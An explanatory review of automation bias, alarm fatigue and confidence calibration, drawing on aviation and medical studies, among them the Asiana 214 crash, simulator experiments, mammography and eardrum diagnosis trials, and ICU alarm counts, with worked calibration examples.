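# Automation bias and lasting changes in confidence after automated decision aids are withdrawn

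## What are automation bias, alarm fatigue and confidence calibration?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. It was first discussed mostly in aviation and later in medicine, where software now reads scans, checks prescriptions and monitors vital signs. Alarm fatigue is a related tendency to respond to alarms more slowly or less often after many that were false or needed no action. Both terms describe how people behave while a machine is helping them. When the machine fails, is down for maintenance or isn't available at another hospital, it matters how well people do the task alone and whether they know how well they do it.

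On July 6, 2013, Captain Lee Kang Kuk was landing an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 in San Francisco without the airport's glideslope, a radio signal that helps pilots follow the right path down to the runway. Construction work had put it out of service. Lee had flown nearly 10,000 hours for Asiana, but fewer than 45 in a 777. After the plane crashed, investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked him whether he had been concerned about his ability to land by eye. He answered "very concerned, yea", as KQED reported in *Asiana Pilot Was 'Very Concerned' About Landing at SFO Before Crash*. He went ahead because other crews had been landing without the glideslope, and he felt he could not say he was unable to. According to the NTSB's slides, *Operational Factors*, he had never before flown a visual approach without a glideslope outside a simulator.

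Lee also believed that the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust to hold a chosen speed, would keep the aircraft from getting too slow. But during the descent he had disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode that does not control airspeed. Neither he nor the two other pilots watching the approach noticed the change. The aircraft slowed from its target of 137 knots to 103 and struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

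The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* attributes the crash to the crew's handling of the descent, the accidental loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abort the landing. It attributes the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It does not list the missing glideslope as a cause, so the crash is weak evidence about how losing an aid affects a pilot. However, the pilot doubted himself and trusted a machine within the same few minutes, so those two attitudes need separate names.

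### The basic terms

A decision aid is any automated system that alerts, recommends or decides alongside a person, such as an autothrottle, a bedside monitor or an AI that suggests a diagnosis. Trust in the aid is how far a person believes they can depend on it. Self-confidence is the probability a person states that their own decision is correct. Lee had little confidence in his visual approach and a good deal of trust in the autothrottle. He also told investigators that he was "not so confident" in his knowledge of the 777's automatic flight systems, which suggests that people can rely on a machine they know they do not fully understand.

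Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous drug combination because the prescribing software gave no warning. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation although other available evidence contradicts it, as when a doctor prescribes the dose the software recommends even though the kidney results on the same screen plainly contradict it. Nobody can tell an omission error from an ordinary oversight by looking at one case, since the doctor might have missed the combination without any software. The Asiana crew's failure to notice the falling speed looks like an omission error, but tired and busy crews also miss things on aircraft with no autothrottle.

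Alarm fatigue, by contrast, makes people respond too little. The same nurse could be slow to answer a heart monitor that has given false alarms all night and quick to accept whatever rate an infusion pump proposes. People therefore don't have one general level of reliance on machines.

### Checking confidence against accuracy

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of decisions that are correct. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose average forecast is a 60% chance of rain. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 60% of days in the long run. Similarly, a doctor who claims 80% confidence in their diagnoses but is right 65% of the time is overconfident, and one who claims 60% but is right 75% of the time is underconfident. Lee's "very concerned" cannot be tested this way, because he gave no probability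 and made only one landing.

People are usually not very good at matching their confidence to their accuracy. *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* covers 814 diagnoses by 69 doctors in training, who got about 42% of them right. On a scale from 0 to 1, their confidence was on average 0.18 higher than their accuracy. It was 0.53 too high on the diagnoses they got wrong and 0.30 too low on the ones they got right. These last two figures are less alarming than they sound, since any confidence above 0 counts as too high for a wrong diagnosis and any below 1 counts as too low for a right one.

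A comparison of average confidence with average accuracy can hide a lot. A person who is overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones may come out looking perfect. Researchers who test the confidence of machine-learning models therefore sort predictions into bands by stated confidence and check each band separately. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), and Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, applied it to people, with four bands for each set of 40 income predictions. The formula is:

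ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of decisions in band m, N is the total number of decisions, accₘ is the share of decisions in the band that were correct, and confₘ is the average confidence stated in that band. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction, and Σ means the sum over all bands. An ECE of zero means that average confidence matches accuracy in every band, although there may still be miscalibration within a band that the measure can't detect.

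A hypothetical doctor makes 40 yes-or-no decisions and states a confidence in each. The confidence scale starts at 50%, because a doctor who thought an answer was less than 50% likely to be right would choose the other one.

| Confidence band | Decisions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap × decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–62% | 10 | 56% | 6 | 60% | 4 | 40 |
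| 63–75% | 10 | 70% | 6 | 60% | 10 | 100 |
| 76–87% | 12 | 80% | 9 | 75% | 5 | 60 |
| 88–100% | 8 | 95% | 6 | 75% | 20 | 160 |

The last column adds up to 360, and dividing by 40 gives an ECE of 9 percentage points, or 0.09. The doctor's overall confidence was 74.5% and overall accuracy 67.5%, a difference of only 7 points. The ECE is larger because the doctor was slightly underconfident in the lowest band, which offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere in the overall averages. The ECE doesn't show whether someone is overconfident or underconfident, so it should be reported with the difference between overall confidence and accuracy.

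Forty decisions is also a small sample. One more correct decision in the top band would have raised the doctor's accuracy there to 87.5% and lowered the overall ECE from 9 points to 6.5. The ECE of a small sample also cannot always reach zero, because ten decisions made at 75% confidence can be 70% or 80% correct, but not 75%. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports simulations in which the banded ECE sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated the true error, and the best number of bands grew with the number of decisions. Adding bands does not always help, because each then holds fewer decisions, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that nearly empty bands make the total unreliable.

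In a wide band, however, opposite errors can cancel, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. The third row of the table has twelve decisions with an average confidence of 80%, nine of them correct. If six of these were at 76% and all correct, and the other six were at 84% and only half correct, the doctor would have been 24 points underconfident on the first six and 34 points overconfident on the others, yet the band would still show a gap of 5 points. A change of two or three points in one person's ECE over 40 decisions means very little. Averages over a few hundred people are steadier, but averaging does not remove an error caused by the choice of bands.

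### Knowing which decisions are the bad ones

Well-calibrated confidence can still be nearly useless for deciding which cases to check. A second doctor who makes ten decisions, gets six right and says "60%" every time would have an ECE of zero, because all ten decisions fall in one band where confidence and accuracy are both 60%. But the doctor has given no hint about which four patients need a second look. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* makes the same point about software that gives every case the same base rate. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, treat this as the weakest form of calibration, in which the stated probability is right for all cases taken together but not necessarily for any smaller group of them. In the strongest form, the stated probability would be right for each individual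 case.

The missing quality is metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates their correct decisions from their incorrect ones. Fleming and Lau describe the opposite case, a person who is right 60% of the time and states 90% confidence for every correct answer and 80% for every wrong one. Over ten decisions, her average confidence would be 86%, which is far too high, and her ECE would be 38 points using the bands from the table above. But a colleague who knew her habits could catch all four mistakes by rechecking everything she rated below 85%, which would be hard to do with the doctor who always says 60%.

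 The second doctor's ratings offer no such handle.

A common measure of sensitivity is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision was made with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the doctor who always says 60% and 1 for the woman in Fleming and Lau's example. Real people fall in between. The medical residents' average confidence rating was 6.2 on right diagnoses and 5.2 on wrong ones, so they had only a rough sense of when they were wrong.

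Sensitivity also depends on how hard the task is. Someone who is purely guessing cannot tell good guesses from bad, however honest and reflective they are. If accuracy falls when a study takes an aid away, sensitivity will probably fall too, even in a person whose insight has not changed. Fleming and Lau therefore recommend the ratio meta-d′/d′. Here, d′ is a standard measure of how well a person tells two kinds of case apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and 0.7 means that the confidence ratings do not reflect 30% of the evidence behind the decisions.

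### Losing a tool and changing as a person

Withdrawal is the removal of a decision aid from someone who has been working with it, and unaided performance is accuracy or skill with no aid available. Suppose a radiologist finds 90 of every 100 tumours with an AI and 80 after the hospital switches it off. This drop doesn't show that the AI made the radiologist worse. The AI may have been finding ten tumours that the radiologist never could, just as glasses let people read better without changing their eyes.

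In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) built a framework around this distinction. They use the term "residual human state" for what a person carries forward after working with an AI, and they define the effect of that work as a difference between two histories. For the radiologist, the comparison is with a similar colleague who read scans over the same months without the AI. If the colleague also finds 80 tumours, the radiologist's drop from 90 came from losing the tool. If the colleague finds 85, the gap of five suggests deskilling, a decline in unaided performance caused by earlier use of an aid. A colonoscopy study investigated possible deskilling and found lower unaided detection after routine exposure to AI.

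Lee's landing cannot show whether relying on automation erodes pilots' manual flying skills. The NTSB slides describe him as experienced but lacking critical flying skills, and Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible. That policy may have eroded his manual flying skills, or he may never have learned to fly a 777 by hand in his few hours on it. There was no matched pilot with a different history to compare him with.

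Confidence needs the same treatment, because it moves for reasons that have nothing to do with machines. In *Effectiveness of adults’ spontaneous exploration while perceiving affordances for squeezing through doorways*, people judged whether they could fit through gaps of different widths. Their confidence rose slightly over repeated blocks in every condition, with no decision aid anywhere. A sound study therefore measures confidence before, during and after use of the aid, and measures a comparison group at the same times. Here are invented averages for two groups doing the same tasks:

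| Group | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used an aid in the middle stage | 70% | 80% | 78% |
| Never used the aid | 70% | 74% | 76% |

Confidence rose by 8 points in the group that had the aid (first row) and by 6 points with practice alone (second row), so the aid accounts for 2 points. A before-and-after comparison of the first group would therefore overstate the aid's effect. It could also miss a negative effect. If the first group had ended at 70%, the comparison would have shown no change, even though the aid had left people 6 points less confident than they would otherwise have been. This reasoning assumes that people were randomly assigned to the aid. If they chose for themselves, the two groups may have differed from the start even though their averages were equal.

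A real increase in confidence may be justified if the aid taught people something and their accuracy rose by the same 2 points. Researchers therefore have to score accuracy as well as confidence at every stage to tell whether calibration got better or worse.

*Random Feedback Makes Listeners Tone-Deaf* has this design, though with misleading feedback in place of a decision aid. Listeners judged melodies in four blocks and said whether they were sure. In the experimental group, confidence fell during two blocks of random feedback and rose back towards its starting level in a recovery block. The control group had no such dip. Averaged over all four blocks, the two groups were equally confident, so a study without separate stages would have missed the effect. Li and colleagues also measured people before, during and after working with an AI, but all of their participants used it, which makes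 it harder to separate the AI's effect from that of practice.

"Lasting" is a matter of time as well. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues attach every effect to a stated interval after the last use of the aid, which they write as τ:

effect at τ = state at τ after one history − state at τ after the other history

An effect measured ten minutes after an aid is withdrawn may disappear within a week, or it may grow. If it shrinks, either the treated group or the comparison group may have changed. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found an example in data from 375 people who held mistaken beliefs about psychology. Some talked with an AI that argued against their belief, and others had a neutral AI conversation. Right afterwards, belief was about 37 points lower in the first group than in the second, on a 100-point scale. Two months later, the difference was about 21 points. Only 6 points of that 16-point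 drop came from the corrected group returning towards their old belief. The other 10 came from a fall in the neutral group's belief, perhaps partly because the researchers had picked each person's strongest mistaken belief, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people are asked again. More people had also dropped out of the neutral group by then, which makes the split between 6 and 10 less certain.

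In this framework, competence, reliance, bias and awareness of one's own performance are separate and may change in different directions after the same experience with an AI. If a hospital finds that its doctors detect fewer tumours after the AI is withdrawn, it would still have to ask them for confidence ratings to learn whether they had noticed the decline. Field studies in hospitals and cockpits have mostly measured performance. Most of the direct evidence on confidence after withdrawal comes from laboratory experiments, and most of those last no more than an hour or so.

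## Why do pilots and clinicians follow automated advice that is wrong?

Automation bias mostly develops with aids that work well. A doctor who starts using prescribing software may at first compare every suggested dose with the patient's kidney results. The doses are right week after week, and the comparisons take time that other patients need. So the doctor compares less often, or glances at the kidney results without taking them in. When the software then makes a mistake, the doctor makes an omission or commission error that reading the kidney results carefully would have prevented. Many such mistakes do no visible harm, so the doctor may never hear of them and has no reason to resume checking.

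Checking less can be reasonable. If an aid errs once in 100 cases, someone who spends 30 seconds checking each recommendation works for 50 minutes to catch one error. That may be worthwhile for prescriptions but not for spelling corrections. To show that people rely on an aid more than they should, researchers therefore need a task in which checking is quick and the other evidence is clearly better than the aid.

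### The flight experiments

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, built such a task in the 1990s with Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student "flew" eight trials of a little over eight minutes, using a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. There were 100 of these events in all. Half the students also had an automated monitor that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers had programmed it to miss six events and give a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the monitor could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

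Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. This comparison is the best evidence that omission errors are more than ordinary oversights, and nobody can make it for the Asiana crew. The students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one followed none, and 23% followed all six.

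Even so, the monitor helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They got 83 right instead of 72 on the 88 events where it worked, but fewer than 6 instead of nearly 12 on the 12 events where it failed. At these rates, the monitor would no longer help overall once it failed on roughly one event in five. This estimate assumes that every event matters equally, which is hardly true in a cockpit, and that students would follow a much worse monitor in the same way.

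In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots rather than students. They put 25 pilots of highly automated airliners in a flight simulator. The automation failed at several points, for example by not loading a new altitude correctly, and the pilots missed more than half of these failures although their displays showed them. The simulator also gave a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine readings were normal, and every pilot who got the warning during the flight shut the engine down.

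The pilots could have defended the shutdown as a gamble, since ignoring a fire is worse than flying on one engine. Instead, when they explained their decisions afterwards, many "remembered" signs of fire that the simulator had never shown them. These false memories may have formed during the emergency or only later, when someone asked for reasons. Either way, a pilot's own account is poor evidence of whether they checked anything.

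### Why people stop looking

The oldest explanation is that people follow automated advice to save effort. Mosier and colleagues described reliance on automated cues as a "heuristic", or shortcut. If that is right, people should defer more when checking is harder, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that they do. Skitka's students fit the explanation less well. Their gauges were on the same screen as the monitor's messages, so they could check them at a glance. Students with the monitor also found the task just as difficult as students without it, said they tried just as hard, and were no better at tracking the target, so any effort they saved did not go into tracking.

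People who take a shortcut may not look at the other evidence at all, or they may look at it and give it too little weight. To separate these possibilities, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane with two engines. The on-board computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each of which stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The choices split almost evenly, with an average score of 0.01 for the plane and −0.01 for a similar story about a car.

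Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from not checking, because people who saw both sources chose the more reliable one. This is reasonable, but the students had no time pressure or other tasks, and they were told that the gauges were right 80% of the time, which real pilots are not. The average for the plane story also combines two clusters of students, one that leaned towards the computer and another that leaned about as far towards the gauges.

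Another explanation is that people treat the aid as a colleague and leave part of the job to it, much as people often work less hard in groups than alone. In Skitka's first experiment, students who agreed that the monitor let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They answered after the task, so some may have been excusing their errors. Mosier and colleagues found a similar pattern among pilots. Those who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, although making pilots accountable as part of the experiment did not change their performance. The researchers looked for this link only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

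People expect an aid that has been right many times to be right again, and this learned trust must be part of the explanation. But Skitka's students followed their monitor even though they underestimated its reliability. It was 94% reliable at announcing events, and their average estimate was 81%. It is less clear whether the more sceptical students made fewer errors. The correlations in Skitka's report suggest that students who thought the monitor gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but the report draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures.

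Aviation researchers had long studied complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than the job requires, but had mostly treated automation bias as a separate decision-making problem. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Part of their evidence was that people miss failures of an automated system mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and catch nearly all of them when monitoring is their only task.

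In their model, a person's disposition and the aid's past record make them more or less ready to rely on it. When the workload is high, this readiness leads them to pay less attention to the raw evidence. They may then skip a check, or look straight at a gauge that contradicts the aid without taking in what it shows. They become readier to rely on the aid if nothing bad happens, and less ready if they notice a failure. The model therefore treats effort, trust and shared responsibility as influences on attention rather than as competing explanations. It includes so many factors that it would be hard to prove wrong, since nearly any result could be attributed to some mix of person, workload and machine.

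Eye tracking tests this more directly. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers a study, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, in which ten people who read mammograms reviewed the same cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers a reader found fell from 71% to 39%. The readers' eyes also settled on fewer points per second (0.44 instead of 0.47) and stayed on each one for less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56).

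The direction of these changes fits the attention account, but changes of about 6% and 4% look too small to explain why readers missed nearly half the cancers they had found on their own. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, which is closer to the discounting that Skitka had ruled out. The study was also small, and the AI had missed more than a third of the cancers in it.

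### Wrong advice in medicine

In the best-known medical experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists thus went through a short version of the usual sequence, in which a run of good advice is followed by failures.

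Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, that figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so it isn't known how well the same radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions without one. If those 12 were harder than the rest, the wrong advice caused less of the drop than it appears.

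*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students, first without the aid and then with it. Participants looked at 21 photographs of eardrums and had to distinguish between acute ear infections, fluid behind the eardrum and healthy ears. Straight afterwards, they saw the same images in a new order, with probabilities from an AI that one of the researchers had made up. The AI favoured the right diagnosis for 18 images, and accuracy on those rose from 67% to 83%. It favoured a wrong diagnosis for the other three, which were evidently hard even without the aid, and the wrong advice reduced accuracy on them from 41% to 25%.

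Wrong advice from a language model can be harder to spot because it comes with fluent reasoning. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians from hospitals and other medical institutions in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six written cases. They could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group saw only correct advice, while the other saw advice in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three cases. The second group's diagnostic scores were more than ten percentage points lower.

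*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares physicians given faulty advice with physicians given error-free advice. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the help that the error-free group got on the three cases where the other group's advice was wrong. The trial doesn't show whether physicians did worse with faulty advice than they would have with no advice.

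### Do experience, training or a colleague protect people?

Experience seems to help, though less than one might hope. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. There were only five of them, averaging more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a much stronger effect in breast imaging, where a higher level of training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%. That estimate comes from about 20 residents who read text descriptions instead of images.

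The eardrum study is more awkward. Hedman and colleagues write that the most experienced doctors were not misled by incorrect suggestions. Their own figures for the three images with wrong advice say otherwise:

| Clinical experience | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong advice | Drop (points) | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 | 51% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 | 40% |
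| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 | 36% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 | 36% |

The most experienced doctors lost more percentage points of accuracy than any other group because they had more correct answers to lose. As a share of their unaided accuracy, they lost less than the students and the newest doctors. The claim that they were not misled seems to rest on an index that was 0.9 for this group, where values above 1 are meant to show that the AI misled people. The index appears to be the number of correct answers that people gave up after wrong advice, divided by the number they kept. If so, the experienced doctors gave up about 47% of their correct answers, which contradicts the claim. The study also had only 34 of these doctors and three images, so small differences between the groups are weak evidence.

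In aviation, more experience can even go with more errors. The pilots in the fire-warning experiment were all professionals, and in one of Mosier's studies the more experienced pilots made more omission errors. Perhaps experience has two opposing effects. It gives a radiologist with 15 years of practice a better independent opinion to weigh against the aid's, but it also gives a pilot thousands of uneventful hours on automated aircraft in which to stop checking. None of these studies measured the two effects separately.

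Having a second crew member made no significant difference to omission or commission errors when Skitka tested 144 students on the same kind of flight task. Half of the crews had one person and half had two. Crews of both sizes together averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six chances each. The partner also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, as a stand-in for a co-pilot's other duties, and only the pilot could press the buttons. Two people who are both free to watch might do better, but real co-pilots have other duties too, and a parallel simulator study with professional crews also found that automation bias persisted.

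The same experiment compared three briefings. Students told only that they *could* verify the monitor's instructions made 3.84 commission errors on average. Those told that they *must* verify them made 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. A third group, taught what omission and commission errors are and why people make them, made 2.59. Neither this training nor the word "Verify", which appeared beside every instruction for half the crews, reduced omission errors. This makes sense for the prompt, since it appears only when the monitor gives an instruction and so can't remind anyone to check for failures the monitor misses.

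Qazi's physicians had far more training than Skitka's students and still did worse with faulty advice. Sánchez (2026) counts this among the evidence that reliance can do harm in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis. The trial can't show whether AI training helps, because everyone in it had received that training, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

### When people reject good advice

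People also reject advice that is right. In the eardrum study, a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI then favoured the right one 1,530 times. The participant switched to the right diagnosis 784 times and stayed wrong 746 times. Wrong advice made people give up a correct answer 174 times out of 322. Rejecting right advice therefore accounted for more than four times as many errors as giving up a correct answer, mainly because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

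These counts may overstate the number of rejections. They add up to a final accuracy of 70%, but Hedman and colleagues report 75% elsewhere, and the mismatch is in the images with correct advice. Even so, the fictitious AI was right on 86% of images, so a participant who had always copied it would have beaten the group's average by 11 percentage points. Nobody had told the participants how accurate it was, so caution was sensible, but in hindsight most of them relied on it too little.

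*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues that Sánchez also reviews, found a wider gap for GPT-4. On written cases, GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, while physicians who could use it scored 76%. Physicians with conventional resources scored 74%, and the difference between the two groups of physicians could easily be chance. Distrust may not explain all of the 16-point gap between GPT-4 and the physicians who could use it. Some may have rejected good suggestions, but others may never have got them because they asked the wrong questions.

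People can also resist some kinds of bad advice. In Chen's eye-tracking study, the same readers who missed so many cancers that the AI had not marked were willing to dismiss its false marks. On cases where the AI marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39% of healthy women with the AI and 21% without it. Readers can look again at a marked spot and reject the mark, but when the AI misses a cancer, they have no mark to question. Some marks also carried low suspicion scores, which may have reassured readers about spots that would otherwise have worried them.

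A change of mind is therefore not always a sign of bias. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 87 compared people working with and without AI. The results favoured AI assistance in 76 of those 87. Most of them measured short-term performance on a task, often in controlled settings, so they provide little evidence about effects on patients. But they make it implausible that clinicians would generally do better by ignoring AI.

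People need to rely on the aid more when it is right than when it is wrong, and the eardrum results are most discouraging on this point. Correct advice corrected 51% of wrong answers, and wrong advice replaced 54% of correct ones. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found something similar when 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The chatbot helped on balance, with 65 students becoming more accurate and 26 less. Both groups rated it as more influential than did the students whose accuracy had not changed. They could tell that the chatbot had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate.

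## What do frequent false alarms do to trust and response?

Alarm fatigue is the opposite failure to automation bias, and is easier to sympathise with because most alarms for rare events are false even when the device is very accurate.

Suppose a monitor watches for an event that happens in 1 of every 1,000 cases. It sounds in 99% of the cases where the event happens (its sensitivity) and in 5% of the cases where it doesn't (its false-alarm rate). In 100,000 cases there will be 100 events, and the monitor will sound for 99 of them. It will also sound for 5% of the other 99,900 cases, which makes 4,995 false alarms. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are true, or about 2%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

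P(event | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019

Most of the alarms are false because cases without the event outnumber cases with it by 999 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only one true alarm. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.1%. If the same monitor were used among sicker patients, with the event happening in 1 of 10 cases, 69% of its alarms would be true.

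The monitor stays silent in 94,906 of the 100,000 cases, and only one of those cases contains an event. A nurse therefore has almost no reason to doubt this monitor when it is silent, despite having good reason to doubt its alarms.

### Why designers set thresholds low

An alarm goes off when a measurement crosses a threshold. Readings from healthy and sick patients overlap, so a threshold that catches nearly all the sick patients also flags many healthy ones. Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms increases missed events, and vice versa. Only a better measurement can reduce both. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that manufacturers deliberately choose settings with low specificity, meaning that many patients without a problem set off the alarm.

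A low alarm threshold can be a sensible choice. The monitor in the example gives about 50 false alarms for each true one, so answering every alarm is worthwhile if a missed event is more than 50 times as bad as a wasted check, as a missed cardiac arrest surely is. But this holds only if staff answer the fifty-first alarm as promptly as the first. Designers will set the threshold too low if they count the events that the device misses but not those that tired staff miss after the alarm has sounded.

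*From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 paper on AI in critical care, proposes setting the alert threshold by starting from the number of alerts staff will accept. In its example, software scores each patient in a 20-bed unit six times a day. If 5% of the 120 scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day, and if only 20% of those are useful, about five of the six waste their time. A unit that will tolerate two alerts a day has to keep the alert rate below 1.7%. This limits the workload, but somebody still has to check how many sick patients score below the threshold.

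### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

People can depend on an alarm system by acting when it sounds, which the researcher Joachim Meyer called compliance, and by staying at ease when it is silent, which he called reliance, a narrower use of the word than usual. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors. In Meyer's analysis, an ideal user's compliance would depend only on the share of alarms that are true, and their reliance only on how often silence means that all is well. False alarms should then reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

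Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. They had 32 students use a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place while watching a gauge. The students had to work out in their heads whether the gauge had left its safe range and press a key when it had. These failures occurred in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no aid, and the others had one of three aids that announced failures aloud. Students with an imperfect aid knew which kind of error it would make.

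| Aid | True alarms | Silent trials without a failure | Average response time on true-alarm trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.37 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.69 s |
| None (same failures, no alarm) | – | – | 0.91 s |

Misses had the effect Meyer's distinction predicts. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its few alarms as quickly as students with the perfect aid did. But when the aid was silent, they watched the gauge, so they tracked the ball less accurately.

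False alarms did more damage. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to respond as students with the perfect aid, and longer than students with no aid. They still accepted 93% of the true alarms, so they were probably checking the gauge first rather than ignoring the voice. This delay is a mild form of the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people respond to true ones more slowly or not at all. The checking didn't always work, since the students also accepted 35% of the false alarms.

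These students tracked the ball poorly even while the aid was silent, when they could safely have ignored the gauge because the aid never missed a failure. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for students with the miss-prone aid, a difference that could be due to chance. Both errors were higher than with the perfect aid or no aid. False alarms therefore reduced students' reliance on the aid's silence as well as their compliance with its alarms.

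Dixon and colleagues suggest that the frequent announcements may have been distracting, or that false alarms are so noticeable that they make the whole system seem unreliable. Students may also have watched the gauge so that they could judge the next alarm faster, although they were slower than everyone else. With only about eight students in each group, the experiment can't show which explanation is right. People's stated feelings also don't always match their behaviour. In a mine-detection task with both an automated and a human adviser, changing the automation's false-alarm rate did not change how much people trusted the automation.

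### When ignoring alarms is reasonable

People sometimes answer about the same share of alarms as they expect to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. Whether this is sensible depends on how well they can tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 20 of every 100 alarms are true and a nurse answers 20 of them. If she can't tell them apart and picks at random, she will catch about 4 of the 20 emergencies and make about 16 wasted trips. She would do better to answer every alarm if the emergencies are serious, or none if they are trivial.

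But a nurse can often see the heart trace, or see that the patient is brushing his teeth. If that lets her pick out the 20 true alarms, answering only those 20% is perfect. Most real situations fall between having no such evidence and having enough to identify every true alarm, and it makes sense to want more supporting evidence before acting when more of the alarms are false.

A low response rate is therefore weak evidence of fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined how to tell whether alert fatigue was present. They recommend looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. Most well-known hospital figures do not meet this standard because they cover alarms or dismissals in only one period.

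### Alarms and overrides in hospitals

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, describe the death that drew public attention to alarm fatigue in 2010. A patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. The researchers recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco during March 2013. They counted 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

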